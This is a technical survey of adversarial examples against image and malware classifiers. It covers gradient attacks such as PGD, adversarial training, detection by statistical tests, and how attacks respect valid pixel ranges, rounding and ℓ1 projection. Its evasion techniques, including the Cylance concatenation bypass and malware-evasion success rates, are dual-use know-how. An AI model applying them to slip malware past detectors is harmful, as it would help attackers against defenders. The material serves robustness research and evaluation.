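# Realistic adversarial examples: valid input ranges, statistical detection and the transfer of defences

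## What counts as a valid, undetected or realistic adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Security researchers call this kind of attack evasion. It leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

The best-known adversarial examples involve image classifiers. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a case in which a change invisible to people made a neural network label a lion as a library. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, gave an image a different label after its values were shifted by about the smallest step that an 8-bit file can record.

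A rougher example comes from Cylance, which sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to sort programs into benign and malicious. In July 2019, the security firm Skylight Cyber showed that appending certain strings of text to known malware usually made the product accept it. The CERT Coordination Center's advisory, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), cites a reported success rate of about 85% on the malicious files tested, while Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Anyone who opened one of these files could have seen the extra text, but that didn't matter to the attack as long as the file still ran.

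### The size of a change

Most attacks on images work within a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input. Write $x$ for the original input, $x'$ for the altered one and $\delta = x' - x$ for the list of changes, one per input value. A norm turns that list into a single size:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the norm is the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ1), and with $p = 2$ it is their Euclidean length (ℓ2). As $p$ grows without limit, the norm approaches the largest absolute change (ℓ∞).

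The choice of norm determines which changes count as small. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1, an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ1 size of 78.4. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under all three norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 therefore allows the first change but not the second, while an ℓ1 limit of 1 does the reverse. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) treats norms as reasonable approximations of what people notice in a picture, but adds that none of them measures human perception perfectly.

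### Gradient attacks and adversarial training

To spend the budget well, an attacker can use the model's own gradient. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on input $x$ when the correct label is $y$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss; an attack adjusts $x$ to raise it. The gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

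$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Each input value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the loss, so the change has ℓ∞ size $\varepsilon$. If the loss were exactly linear in $x$, no other change of that size would raise it more. Tiny changes are enough because they add up across inputs. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the output shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ while $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

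Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and corrects after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. They ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as a sign that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture has good experimental support but no proof.

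The same paper states adversarial training, the practice of training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, as a single objective:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst allowed change to each training input, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the results. Three years earlier, Goodfellow and colleagues had used a simpler method that gave equal weight to the loss on clean and on gradient-sign examples, and had cut the error rate on gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD in the inner step, the 2017 models were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, under the strongest attacks the team tried. Those figures are now out of date, but the guarantee still takes the same form. A model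 with low loss for every $\delta$ in $\mathcal{S}$ resists the attacks in $\mathcal{S}$, but the objective doesn't guarantee resistance to changes outside it. For images, $\mathcal{S}$ is usually a small ball of pixel changes, while for malware it would have to include text appended to a file.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read off the label or the probabilities. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) makes this distinction, and slides by Vassilev for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology also list a grey-box class. PGD requires white-box access because it needs gradients. A black-box attacker can instead train a substitute model, attack that, and try the results on the real target,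 since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence matters as much as knowledge of the model, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack was used. A standard attack targets only the classifier, while an adaptive attack also accounts for any defence around it, such as a detector that screens inputs. Grosse and colleagues defended their classifier by adding an output class for adversarial inputs. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this defence on MNIST and found that it caught 98.5% of the examples they had made against the unprotected network. When they aimed the same attack at the protected network, it succeeded every time, with changes about 10% larger on average.

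### From numbers back to objects

An attacker has to deliver an object, such as a file, a stream of network traffic or a sentence, which a feature mapping turns into the numbers the model receives. The objects belong to problem space and the numbers to feature space. For a digital image the two are nearly the same, since an attacker who wants a certain pixel value can write it into the file.

Valid adversarial examples are harder to make for software. The Android malware detector DREBIN reduces an app to a long list of zeros and ones that record which permissions, web addresses and other components it contains. An attack in feature space flips some of those entries, but no procedure turns the resulting list back into an app, so the attacker must edit the real app and see which features result. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury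 and colleagues (2019) analyse the side effects of these edits. Adding a wanted component usually means adding the code it depends on, which switches on unintended features. The attacker aims for $x + \delta$ and gets $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ stands for these side effects. The side effects can push the classifier's score either way, but if $\delta$ was already the strongest possible change in feature space, they can only weaken the attack or leave it as strong.

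Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if there is an attack in feature space that satisfies the constraints there. The converse requires the strong extra condition that, for every permitted change to the features, the attacker knows an edit to the object that produces exactly that change. This holds for pixels but generally not for apps. A successful feature-space attack on a malware detector therefore shows where a weakness may lie, but confirming it requires building the file.

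### Four requirements behind one word

Researchers use "realistic" to mean several things. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, mean that the example corresponds to something that could exist in the real world. Pierazzi and colleagues also want it to look plausible to a human analyst and to survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, call undetectability "a core constraint of a realistic adversary". These usages mix four requirements, which are that an input has values in the valid range, satisfies domain constraints, passes detectors, and matches the statistics of clean data, meaning inputs from the ordinary data distribution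 with no attacker involved. An input can meet any one of these requirements and fail another.

A small perturbation budget is also a separate criterion. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, defines "unrestricted" adversarial examples as images that have no norm bound on the perturbation but that people should still be unable to tell from genuine images.

The simplest requirement is that every value lie between a fixed minimum and maximum, such as 0 and 255 for a stored pixel. Attacks enforce this box constraint by clipping, projection or a change of variables. Satisfying it does little to make an input realistic. Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise with every pixel between 0 and 255, mutated the pixels, and kept whatever raised a network's confidence in some class. For 45 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection,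 this produced images that the network assigned to the class with at least 99% confidence, though they looked like television static to a person. Strictly, these are "fooling images" rather than adversarial examples, since they did not begin as correctly labelled photographs.

Domain constraints are rules that real inputs obey in addition to the valid range of each value. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, sorts them into limits on which features an attacker can change, limits on the structure of the data, and relations between features. For example, an expense record can have every column in range and still break a rule if its total differs from the sum of its items.

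An input can also satisfy the rules of its domain and still look very odd. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes an attack that adds working but inert functions to Windows malware. Its best variants evaded three different classifiers 85–100% of the time, and 86–97% of the evading files tested in an isolated environment kept their malicious behaviour. Simple checks on the structure of the files caught all of them, but raised false alarms 9.5–17.4% of the time. The classifiers under attack ran at thresholds of 0.1% and 1%, so acting on the checks would mean wrongly flagging many more harmless files. Cylance used a similar clue in its 2019 repair, which strengthened its model to detect when certain features became disproportionately heavy.

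Whether an adversarial example goes undetected depends on which detectors the defender runs. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco et al., 2025) distinguishes between evading automatic detection, evading human inspection and surviving compression. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies attacks on driving software that builds road maps from camera images, and uses two vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, to judge whether altered road scenes are realistic. Scenes altered to show plausible environmental conditions passed 79.9–84.4% of the time, compared with 96.5–98.5% for clean images. The models "trivially flagged" images made with more ordinary attacks, either PGD or an adversarial patch.

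A set of inputs can evade one detector and still be statistically abnormal. Kaya and colleagues built adversarial images whose internal representations matched those of clean data at a network's second-to-last layer. A detector applied to that layer flagged only 1% of samples of 100 images each, but detectors applied to most of the earlier layers flagged 80–100%.

Only a set of inputs, not a single input, can match the statistics of clean data. The usual check is a two-sample test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. *USAD* (2026) describes it as a hypothesis test that computes a distance between the suspect batch and a clean one, and declares the suspect batch adversarial if the distance exceeds a threshold chosen to limit false alarms. "Statistically indistinguishable" can therefore only mean that a stated test, at a stated sample size, did not detect a difference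 between the two batches. Keeping the changes to each input small does not guarantee that result. In experiments by Kaya and colleagues, a detector given 30 PGD images identified them as adversarial every time.

Grosse and colleagues argue that adversarial examples must by definition differ statistically from legitimate data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. This seems correct with unlimited data, because inputs on which a classifier always errs cannot follow the same distribution as inputs on which it seldom errs. But the argument does not establish how many inputs a particular test needs to detect the difference, and an attacker may never send that many.

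A batch can also pass a two-sample test even if none of its examples are valid. Suppose an attacker alters 50 expense records so that each total is wrong by a penny. A test on 50 records could easily miss a discrepancy that small, but a program that adds up the items would reject every record.

"Realistic" is most useful as the name for an example that corresponds to an object an attacker could produce and use. The doctored Cylance files qualify, even though their statistics are odd. Three questions remain about each of the four requirements. How much does meeting it reduce the attack's success rate, or increase the size of the change or the computing time? Does a real attacker have to meet it at all? And do defences need training examples that meet it? The last question affects how much a defender has to spend. Across text, network traffic and malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues found that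 realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as unrealistic ones. In the malware case, PGD took 0.002 seconds to produce an altered list of features, while the attack that produced an actual file took 45 seconds. If training on the unrealistic examples protected a model just as well, a defender could avoid the expense of generating realistic ones.

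## How attacks are kept within the valid input range

For pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the box constraint is:

$$0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every } i$$

Under this constraint, how far a pixel can change depends on its original value. A pixel at $x_i$ can fall by at most $x_i$ and rise by at most $1 - x_i$, so a mid-grey pixel can move by half the range in either direction, while a white one can only get darker. An attack that ignores these limits may find a change that fools the network but produces values an image file can't store. Enforcing the limits takes very little computing time, but the choice of method affects how well the attack works.

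### Four ways to enforce the box

The simplest method is to run the attack without limits and clip the result once at the end. However, the optimiser, the routine that searches for the best changes, finds changes that work in combination. Clipping shrinks some of them, and the rest may no longer be enough to fool the network. Addad, Kodjabachian and Meyer (2018), in *Clipping Free Attacks Against Artificial Neural Networks*, give the example of a guitar picture altered so that a network would label it a potpie. Clipping reduced the network's confidence in the false label from 95% to 88%. Their clip limited the change to each pixel to about 1.5% rather than enforcing the valid pixel range, but clipping to that range can weaken an attack in the same way. The example is a single image after 20 optimisation steps, so it is weak evidence of how much confidence is usually lost.

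An attack that clips after every step can adapt to the clipping, because it computes the next gradient at a valid image. PGD usually works this way. With an ℓ∞ budget of $\varepsilon$, PGD can do the projection by clipping each value to between $\max(0, x_i - \varepsilon)$ and $\min(1, x_i + \varepsilon)$, which satisfies both the budget and the valid range. Carlini and Wagner point out a weakness when the optimiser uses momentum, which carries part of its earlier steps into the next one. If clipping moves a pixel back to 1, the stored momentum still includes the move that clipping cancelled, and the next step starts from a different point than the one the optimiser computed.

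A third method puts the clipping inside the objective. Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works, instead of the most damaging change within a fixed budget:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \cdot f(x + \delta) \quad \text{subject to } 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1$$

The function $f$ is zero or less exactly when the model gives the label the attacker wants, and $c$ is a weight the attack finds by binary search. To build the box constraint into the objective, the attacker replaces $f(x+\delta)$ with $f(\min(\max(x+\delta, 0), 1))$. The optimiser's variables can then take any value, so clipping doesn't disturb its momentum. But the optimiser can get stuck. Suppose it has pushed one variable to 1.3. The network receives 1, as it would if the variable were 1.2 or 1.4. The derivative of $f$ with respect to that variable is therefore zero, and gives no indication that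 0.9 might fool the network better.

The fourth method is a change of variables. The attacker optimises over a new variable $w_i$, which can take any value, and sets

$$x'_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i) + 1\big)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, $x'_i$ always lies between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a smoothed version of clipping inside the objective that removes the flat spots. The slope, $2x'_i(1 - x'_i)$, still becomes small near the edges. It is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but about 0.04 for a pixel at 0.98. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 would need an infinite $w_i$, so in practice Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than one half.

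They compared the last three methods on 1,000 random MNIST cases. With their best objective, which works on the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities, all three methods succeeded every time. The average ℓ2 size of the change depended on the method and on which false label the attack aimed for:

| False label | tanh substitution | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping at every step |
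|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest to reach | 1.94 | 2.18 | 1.95 |
| Chosen at random | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| Hardest to reach | 6.03 | 7.50 | 5.89 |

Clipping inside the objective did worst, with changes 12–27% larger than those of the best alternative. Clipping at every step did about as well as tanh, so the problem the team had warned about did little harm here, even though they used Adam, an optimiser with momentum. The choice of objective mattered more. The tanh substitution guarantees a valid image, but it doesn't always give a stronger attack. When the team computed the same objective from the output probabilities instead of the raw scores, the tanh version reached a randomly chosen label 44% of the time, against 63% for clipping inside the objective and 74% for clipping at every step.

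Addad and colleagues adapted it to handle a limit on the change to each pixel as well. They find the interval that satisfies both limits, with ends $l_i$ and $u_i$, and write

$$x'_i = \frac{l_i + u_i}{2} + \frac{u_i - l_i}{2}\tanh(r_i)$$

If a pixel is at 0.98 and can change by at most 0.1, its interval runs from 0.88 to 1. The attack starts at $r_i = 0$, the middle of the interval, so this pixel begins at 0.94 instead of its original value.

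### What clipping removes and how to restore it

Clipping also makes the whole change smaller, so an attack can end up using less of its budget than the attacker intended. Take four pixels and move each by 0.1:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | ℓ2 size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | |
| Intended change | −0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0.200 |
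| After clipping | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.10 | 0.144 |
| Scaled by 1.4, then clipped | −0.02 | +0.14 | +0.02 | −0.14 | 0.200 |

The first pixel can decrease by only 0.02, and the third can increase by only 0.02. Clipping cuts both changes to 0.02, which reduces the ℓ2 size by 28%. Multiplying all four changes by 1.4 before clipping restores the ℓ2 size to exactly 0.2, because the second and fourth pixels have room for the larger changes.

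Finding the right factor is slightly awkward, since a larger factor also causes more clipping. An earlier attack library by Rauber and others used a binary search, which was slow and only approximate. Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, give an exact method. Let $r_i$ be the room that pixel $i$ has in the direction of its change, and $\eta$ the unknown factor. For a target ℓ2 size of $\varepsilon$, the factor has to satisfy

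$$\sum_i \min\big(\eta^2 \delta_i^2,\; r_i^2\big) = \varepsilon^2$$

Each term grows in proportion to $\eta^2$ until its pixel reaches the edge of the range and then stays constant. The sum is therefore piecewise linear in $\eta^2$, and the algorithm only has to find the segment that contains the target.

In the example, pixels 1 and 3 reach their limits at $\eta^2 = (0.02/0.1)^2 = 0.04$. Pixel 2 reaches its limit at 25 and pixel 4 at 100. Up to 0.04, all four pixels contribute 0.01 each, so the sum grows with a slope of 0.04 and reaches 0.0016. After that only two pixels still move, and the slope drops to 0.02. The target is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so

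$$0.0016 + 0.02(\eta^2 - 0.04) = 0.04$$

which gives $\eta^2 = 1.96$ and $\eta = 1.4$. For a full image, the algorithm sorts the points at which pixels reach their limits, adds up the segments between them, and solves one such equation. It works for any norm with finite $p$. It is also differentiable, so a model that learns to generate noise can train through the rescaling step.

The method suits an ℓ2 budget but not an ℓ∞ one. With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1, the scaled changes of 0.14 to the second and fourth pixels would be too large. Scaling is also unnecessary under that limit, because those two pixels had already changed by the full 0.1 before scaling, and the other two could not change further without leaving the valid range.

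Rescaling restores the size of a clipped change but not its direction, because the clipped pixels now make up a smaller share of it. This matters little for random noise, one of the uses Rauber and Bethge propose, but an attack that depends on a carefully chosen direction may still fail after rescaling.

The same calculation can also shrink a change that is still over an ℓ2 attack's budget after clipping. The factor is then below 1, and the result is the exact projection onto the images that satisfy both limits. A simpler method is to shrink the change to the budget first and then clip. This always gives a valid image within the budget, but it can leave some of the budget unused, which is a bigger problem for ℓ1 attacks because they push a few pixels to their limits.

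### Solving for the smallest valid change

Instead of repairing a change after clipping, an attacker can take the box into account when choosing it. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, do this for a linearised classifier, in which straight-line approximations at $x$ replace the model's scores. Suppose the model currently prefers class $a$ over class $b$ by a gap $g = f_a(x) - f_b(x)$, and let $v = \nabla f_a(x) - \nabla f_b(x)$. The attacker wants the smallest $\delta$ that closes the gap and stays in the box. Under the ℓ2 norm, the answer is

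$$\delta_i = \min\big(\max(-\lambda v_i,\; -x_i),\; 1 - x_i\big)$$

Each pixel changes in proportion to its influence on the gap until it reaches the limit of its valid range, and $\lambda$ is the smallest value for which the combined effect of these changes closes the gap.

The four pixels from before show how this differs from clipping. Let $v = (1, -1, -1, 1)$, so that each pixel has equal influence and the useful directions are the same as in the table, and let the gap be 0.3. Without a box, the smallest solution moves every pixel by 0.075. Clipping reduces two of those changes to 0.02, so together the four changes close only 0.19 of the 0.3 gap and the attack fails. With Hein and Andriushchenko's formula, the first and third pixels contribute 0.02 each, and the other two move by 0.13 each to supply the remaining 0.26. The attack succeeds with an ℓ2 size of 0.186, which is the smallest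 possible within the box and 24% larger than the 0.15 needed without it.

To find $\lambda$, the algorithm sorts the values of $\lambda$ at which pixels reach their limits, much as in the rescaling method. For an image with $d$ values, this takes time proportional to $d \log d$. If moving every useful pixel to its limit still doesn't close the gap, the linearised problem has no valid solution. The attacker repeats the calculation for each alternative class and keeps the smallest change. Hein and Andriushchenko also give versions for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms.

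Real networks are not linear, so a change that closes the gap in the approximation may not change the actual label. Hein and Andriushchenko therefore adjust the required reduction in the gap by binary search to find a point on the real decision boundary, where the label changes. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack*, linearise again at every step. Each round solves a box-constrained problem to move towards the boundary, then moves back towards the original image while trying to stay near the boundary. They argue that this converges faster than clipping an unconstrained step afterwards, because the move towards the boundary leaves the attack in place once it reaches a locally best valid image, while clipping can push it away.

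How often the valid input range affects the result depends on how far the attack has to move the input. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) measured the distance from training images to the decision boundary, both with and without clipping after each step. They wanted to know whether networks with larger average distances also do better on test images, so they reported rank correlations between distance and test accuracy rather than the distances themselves. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree completely.

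Clipping made almost no difference when the search could move in any direction. The average correlation across eight groups of networks was 0.094 with or without it. The proposed explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies very close to the original image. Restricting the search to between three and eight directions that accounted for much of the variation in the training data generally forces it to go further. In this restricted search, clipping raised the average correlation from 0.637 to 0.661, and from 0.467 to 0.600 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. It lowered the correlation slightly in two of the eight groups. These results fit the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because clipping could lengthen all the distances without changing how the networks rank.

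### Rounding to whole pixel values

A value can be within the valid range but impossible to store in an ordinary image file, which records each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, the possible values are about 0.0039 apart. Most attacks search over continuous values and round them at the end.

Rounding barely affects large changes. A change of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, and Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely alters the success rate of a gradient-sign attack of that size. But if a change is smaller than half a level, rounding returns the pixel to its original value. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attack shifts each one by 0.4 of a level, the total ℓ2 size is about 0.61, more than three times the size in the four-pixel example, yet rounding removes the attack completely.

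Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, observe that very vulnerable networks such as ResNet-18 can be fooled by perturbations so small that rounding partly destroys them, so the saved image may no longer fool the network. This does not make the network safe, since a slightly larger perturbation may survive rounding.

Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, concluded from the design of 35 attack methods that rounding could affect 29. They then tested 20 open-source tools and found that 14 were less successful after pixel values were rounded to whole numbers. The gap between the success rates before and after rounding exceeded 70% for six tools, and in one case success dropped from 100% to 10%. For ten of the 14, adjusting the settings neither avoided nor reduced the loss. The tools are now old, but the test still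 applies to any attack whose reported success is based on unrounded values.

Rounding pixel values to whole numbers can spoil a small attack, but the attack can often be repaired. Carlini and Wagner searched the whole-number images near the rounded one, changing one pixel value at a time, and restored every attack they tried. They counted an attack as successful only after this step. Many small attacks remain possible with whole-number values. On ImageNet, they could make the Inception v3 network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by a single level.

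Other repairs choose the direction of rounding. *DMS* (2024) describes a method that rounds each fractional value up or down according to the gradient of the loss, so that rounding helps the attack. For each pixel, Bonnet and colleagues weigh keeping the false label against keeping the change hard to detect. They approximate each pixel's effect on the loss as linear, which lets them choose how to round each pixel separately. They then run the rounded image through the network to check it. A binary search finds how much weight the false label needs.

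An attacker can also avoid fractional values from the start. Bu and colleagues built a black-box attack that searches only among images with whole-number pixel values, using only the model's class probabilities. It succeeded close to 100% of the time in their tests on MNIST and ImageNet.

Evaluators can check for rounding losses by saving each adversarial image, then reloading and classifying it. Addad and colleagues did this with PNG files, which keep pixel values exactly. When they limited changes to four levels per pixel, 97.6% of their attacks on one Inception v3 network still produced the intended false label.

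### Hard ranges and observed ranges

The range 0 to 255 is a hard limit because the file format cannot record any other value. An observed range is only the minimum and maximum in the training data, so an attacker may go outside it.

In MNIST, a pixel's observed range can be much narrower than its valid range. Mouton and colleagues mention that the border pixels in the training images are always black, so their observed range is 0 to 0, but anyone can make an image with a white dot in the corner. If an evaluator clipped each pixel to its own observed range, the attack could not change the border, and the model would look more robust than it is. A single minimum and maximum for the whole data set would avoid this error, because MNIST contains both black and white pixels.

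The difference between the range seen in the training data and the range a system accepts matters more for data with no fixed format. Suppose the largest payment in a fraud detector's training data was £12,000. An attacker can still send £15,000 unless the bank refuses it, so £12,000 does not limit the attack. Negative payments may be impossible, but the evidence for that has to come from the payment system, not from their absence in the data. Neither range accounts for relations between features.

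A defender can enforce an observed range by rejecting or clipping inputs that fall outside it before they reach the model. An evaluator may then restrict the attack to that range, provided that the deployed system runs the check. However, the system will also reject or alter legitimate inputs that fall outside the range.

### Ranges after normalisation

Even the correct range causes errors if the attack applies it to the wrong numbers. Most image classifiers first normalise their input, which means that they shift and rescale the pixel values before the network receives them. Bonnet and colleagues list networks whose inputs run from 0 to 1, from −1 to 1 and from −3 to 3. A common form of normalisation subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, often with different values for each colour channel:

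$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \frac{-\mu}{\sigma} \le z \le \frac{1 - \mu}{\sigma}$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the valid range for $z$ is −2 to 2. If an attack works on $z$ but clips it to between 0 and 1, it confines the original pixels to values between 0.5 and 0.75. Clipping alone turns a black pixel mid-grey. The resulting image may well fool the model, but much of the effect then comes from the clipping rather than the adversarial perturbation.

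Conversely, limits that are too wide make an attack look stronger than any that a real file could carry. Clipping $z$ to between −3 and 3, for example, would allow original values from −0.25 to 1.25, a range that includes values no image can contain. Part of the attack's success may disappear when the attacker saves the image.

The perturbation budget also changes scale. When $\sigma$ is 0.25, a limit of 0.1 on $z$ allows the original pixel to change by only 0.025. If the colour channels have different standard deviations, the same limit on $z$ allows different amounts of change to red, green and blue. Two papers that report the same $\varepsilon$ may therefore have tested attacks of quite different sizes.

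One remedy is to convert the range and the budget separately for each channel. It is usually simpler to treat the normaliser and the network as a single classifier, as Bu and colleagues do. The attack then changes ordinary pixel values, and the gradient passes back through the normaliser. Clipping to the range 0 to 1 is correct again, and the attacker can round to whole levels without first undoing the normalisation.

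## Why range limits matter most for attacks that change few values

Clipping pixel values to the valid range most reduces the success of attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested an ℓ1 version of DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear model and takes the smallest step that would change the label. On VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, the attack changed the label of almost 100% of images by altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. But some of the new values lay outside the range 0 to 255, and clipping them to that range cut the success rate to 13%.

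Clipping at every step did not help either, although Carlini and Wagner had lost almost nothing by doing this in their ℓ2 attack. Modas and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of pixels changed. An ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack usually changes nearly every pixel slightly, so few values leave the valid range and each one contributes little. When an attack depends on 19 pixels, clipping a few of them can make it fail.

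### Why an ℓ1 budget concentrates the change

Under an ℓ2 budget, large changes to single pixels use up the budget quickly, because doubling a change uses four times as much of the squared budget. Doubling a change uses only twice as much of an ℓ1 budget. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, an attacker with an ℓ1 budget does best to use all of it on the pixel where the loss rises fastest.

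Suppose three pixels have values (0.9, 0.5, 0.2), the gradient is (3, 2, −1) and the ℓ1 budget is 0.4. Using the whole budget on the first pixel would raise the loss by 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, but that pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches the maximum of 1, so the gain after clipping is 0.3. Raising the first pixel by 0.1 and the second by 0.3 uses the same budget and gains 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, prove that the best ℓ1 step for any linear loss within the valid range takes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each one to its limit until the budget runs out. For CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, they use a budget of 12. The range limit spreads the step over more values. Without it, the best step would change a single value by 12, but each value can change by at most 1, so the step has to change at least 12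 of them. If the original values were distributed evenly between 0 and 1, each would have room to move by one half on average, and the expected number of changed values would be about 24.7.

Their main argument is that the ℓ1 ball is the wrong picture of what an attacker may do. The true allowed set is the part of the ball that lies inside the box:

$$S = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_1 \le \varepsilon\} \cap [0,1]^d$$

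Here $d$ is the number of values in the image. The corners of the ℓ1 ball are the points that use the whole budget on one value, and with a budget of 12 they all lie outside the box. The box also cuts off parts of the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls, but it makes less difference there because the usual budgets are much smaller (0.5 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10).

### Projecting onto both limits at once

Earlier ℓ1 versions of PGD projected each proposed change onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped the result to the valid input range, which often misses the nearest valid point within the budget.

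To find the nearest point, let $v_i$ be the proposed change to pixel $i$ and $r_i$, as before, the room the pixel has in that direction. Croce and Hein's exact projection is

$$\delta_i = \mathrm{sign}(v_i)\,\max\big(0,\; \min(|v_i| - \lambda,\; r_i)\big)$$

The formula reduces every proposed change by the same amount $\lambda$, then clips each one to the available room. If clipping alone brings the total change within budget, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise, $\lambda$ is the value at which the absolute changes add up to $\varepsilon$. A sorting method like Hein and Andriushchenko's finds $\lambda$ in about the same time as it takes to project onto the ball alone.

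For the same three pixels, suppose the attack proposes a change of (0.6, 0.3, −0.1), again with a budget of 0.4:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Proposed change | +0.60 | +0.30 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Room in that direction | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |
| Projected onto the ball | +0.35 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Projected, then clipped | +0.10 | +0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
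| Exact projection | +0.10 | +0.25 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

Projection onto the ball reduces each change by 0.25, or to zero if the change is smaller than that. It assigns 0.35 to the first pixel, which can change by only 0.1 within the valid range, so clipping removes the other 0.25. The attack uses only 0.15 of its budget of 0.4. The exact projection accounts for the valid range from the start and assigns only 0.1 to the first pixel. A reduction of $\lambda = 0.05$ is then enough, and the attack uses the whole budget.

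Reversing the order of the two operations only partly solves the problem. Clipping first gives (0.1, 0.3, −0.1), and projecting that onto the ball gives about (0.067, 0.267, −0.067). The result uses the full 0.4 but unnecessarily pulls the first pixel back from its limit. Its Euclidean distance from the proposed change is 0.535, compared with 0.505 for the exact projection.

Croce and Hein prove that projecting and then clipping never leaves the image further from the original in ℓ1 distance than the exact projection, and leaves it strictly closer under fairly weak conditions. In simulations with random images, the gap was largest when each step changed fewer than about 50 values. The exact projection stayed at the edge of the budget, while projecting and then clipping landed well inside it. SLIDE, Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 ℓ1 attack, changes 31 values per step on CIFAR-10, so it had trouble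 reaching large parts of the allowed set.

### Lower robustness estimates and better training

Croce and Hein built the exact projection into ℓ1-APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It begins by changing a fifth of the values at each step and gradually changes fewer. Its stronger form searches first with three times the real budget, then with twice the budget, and finally with the budget itself. They combined ℓ1-APGD with two other attacks, one black-box, in a test suite called ℓ1-AutoAttack.

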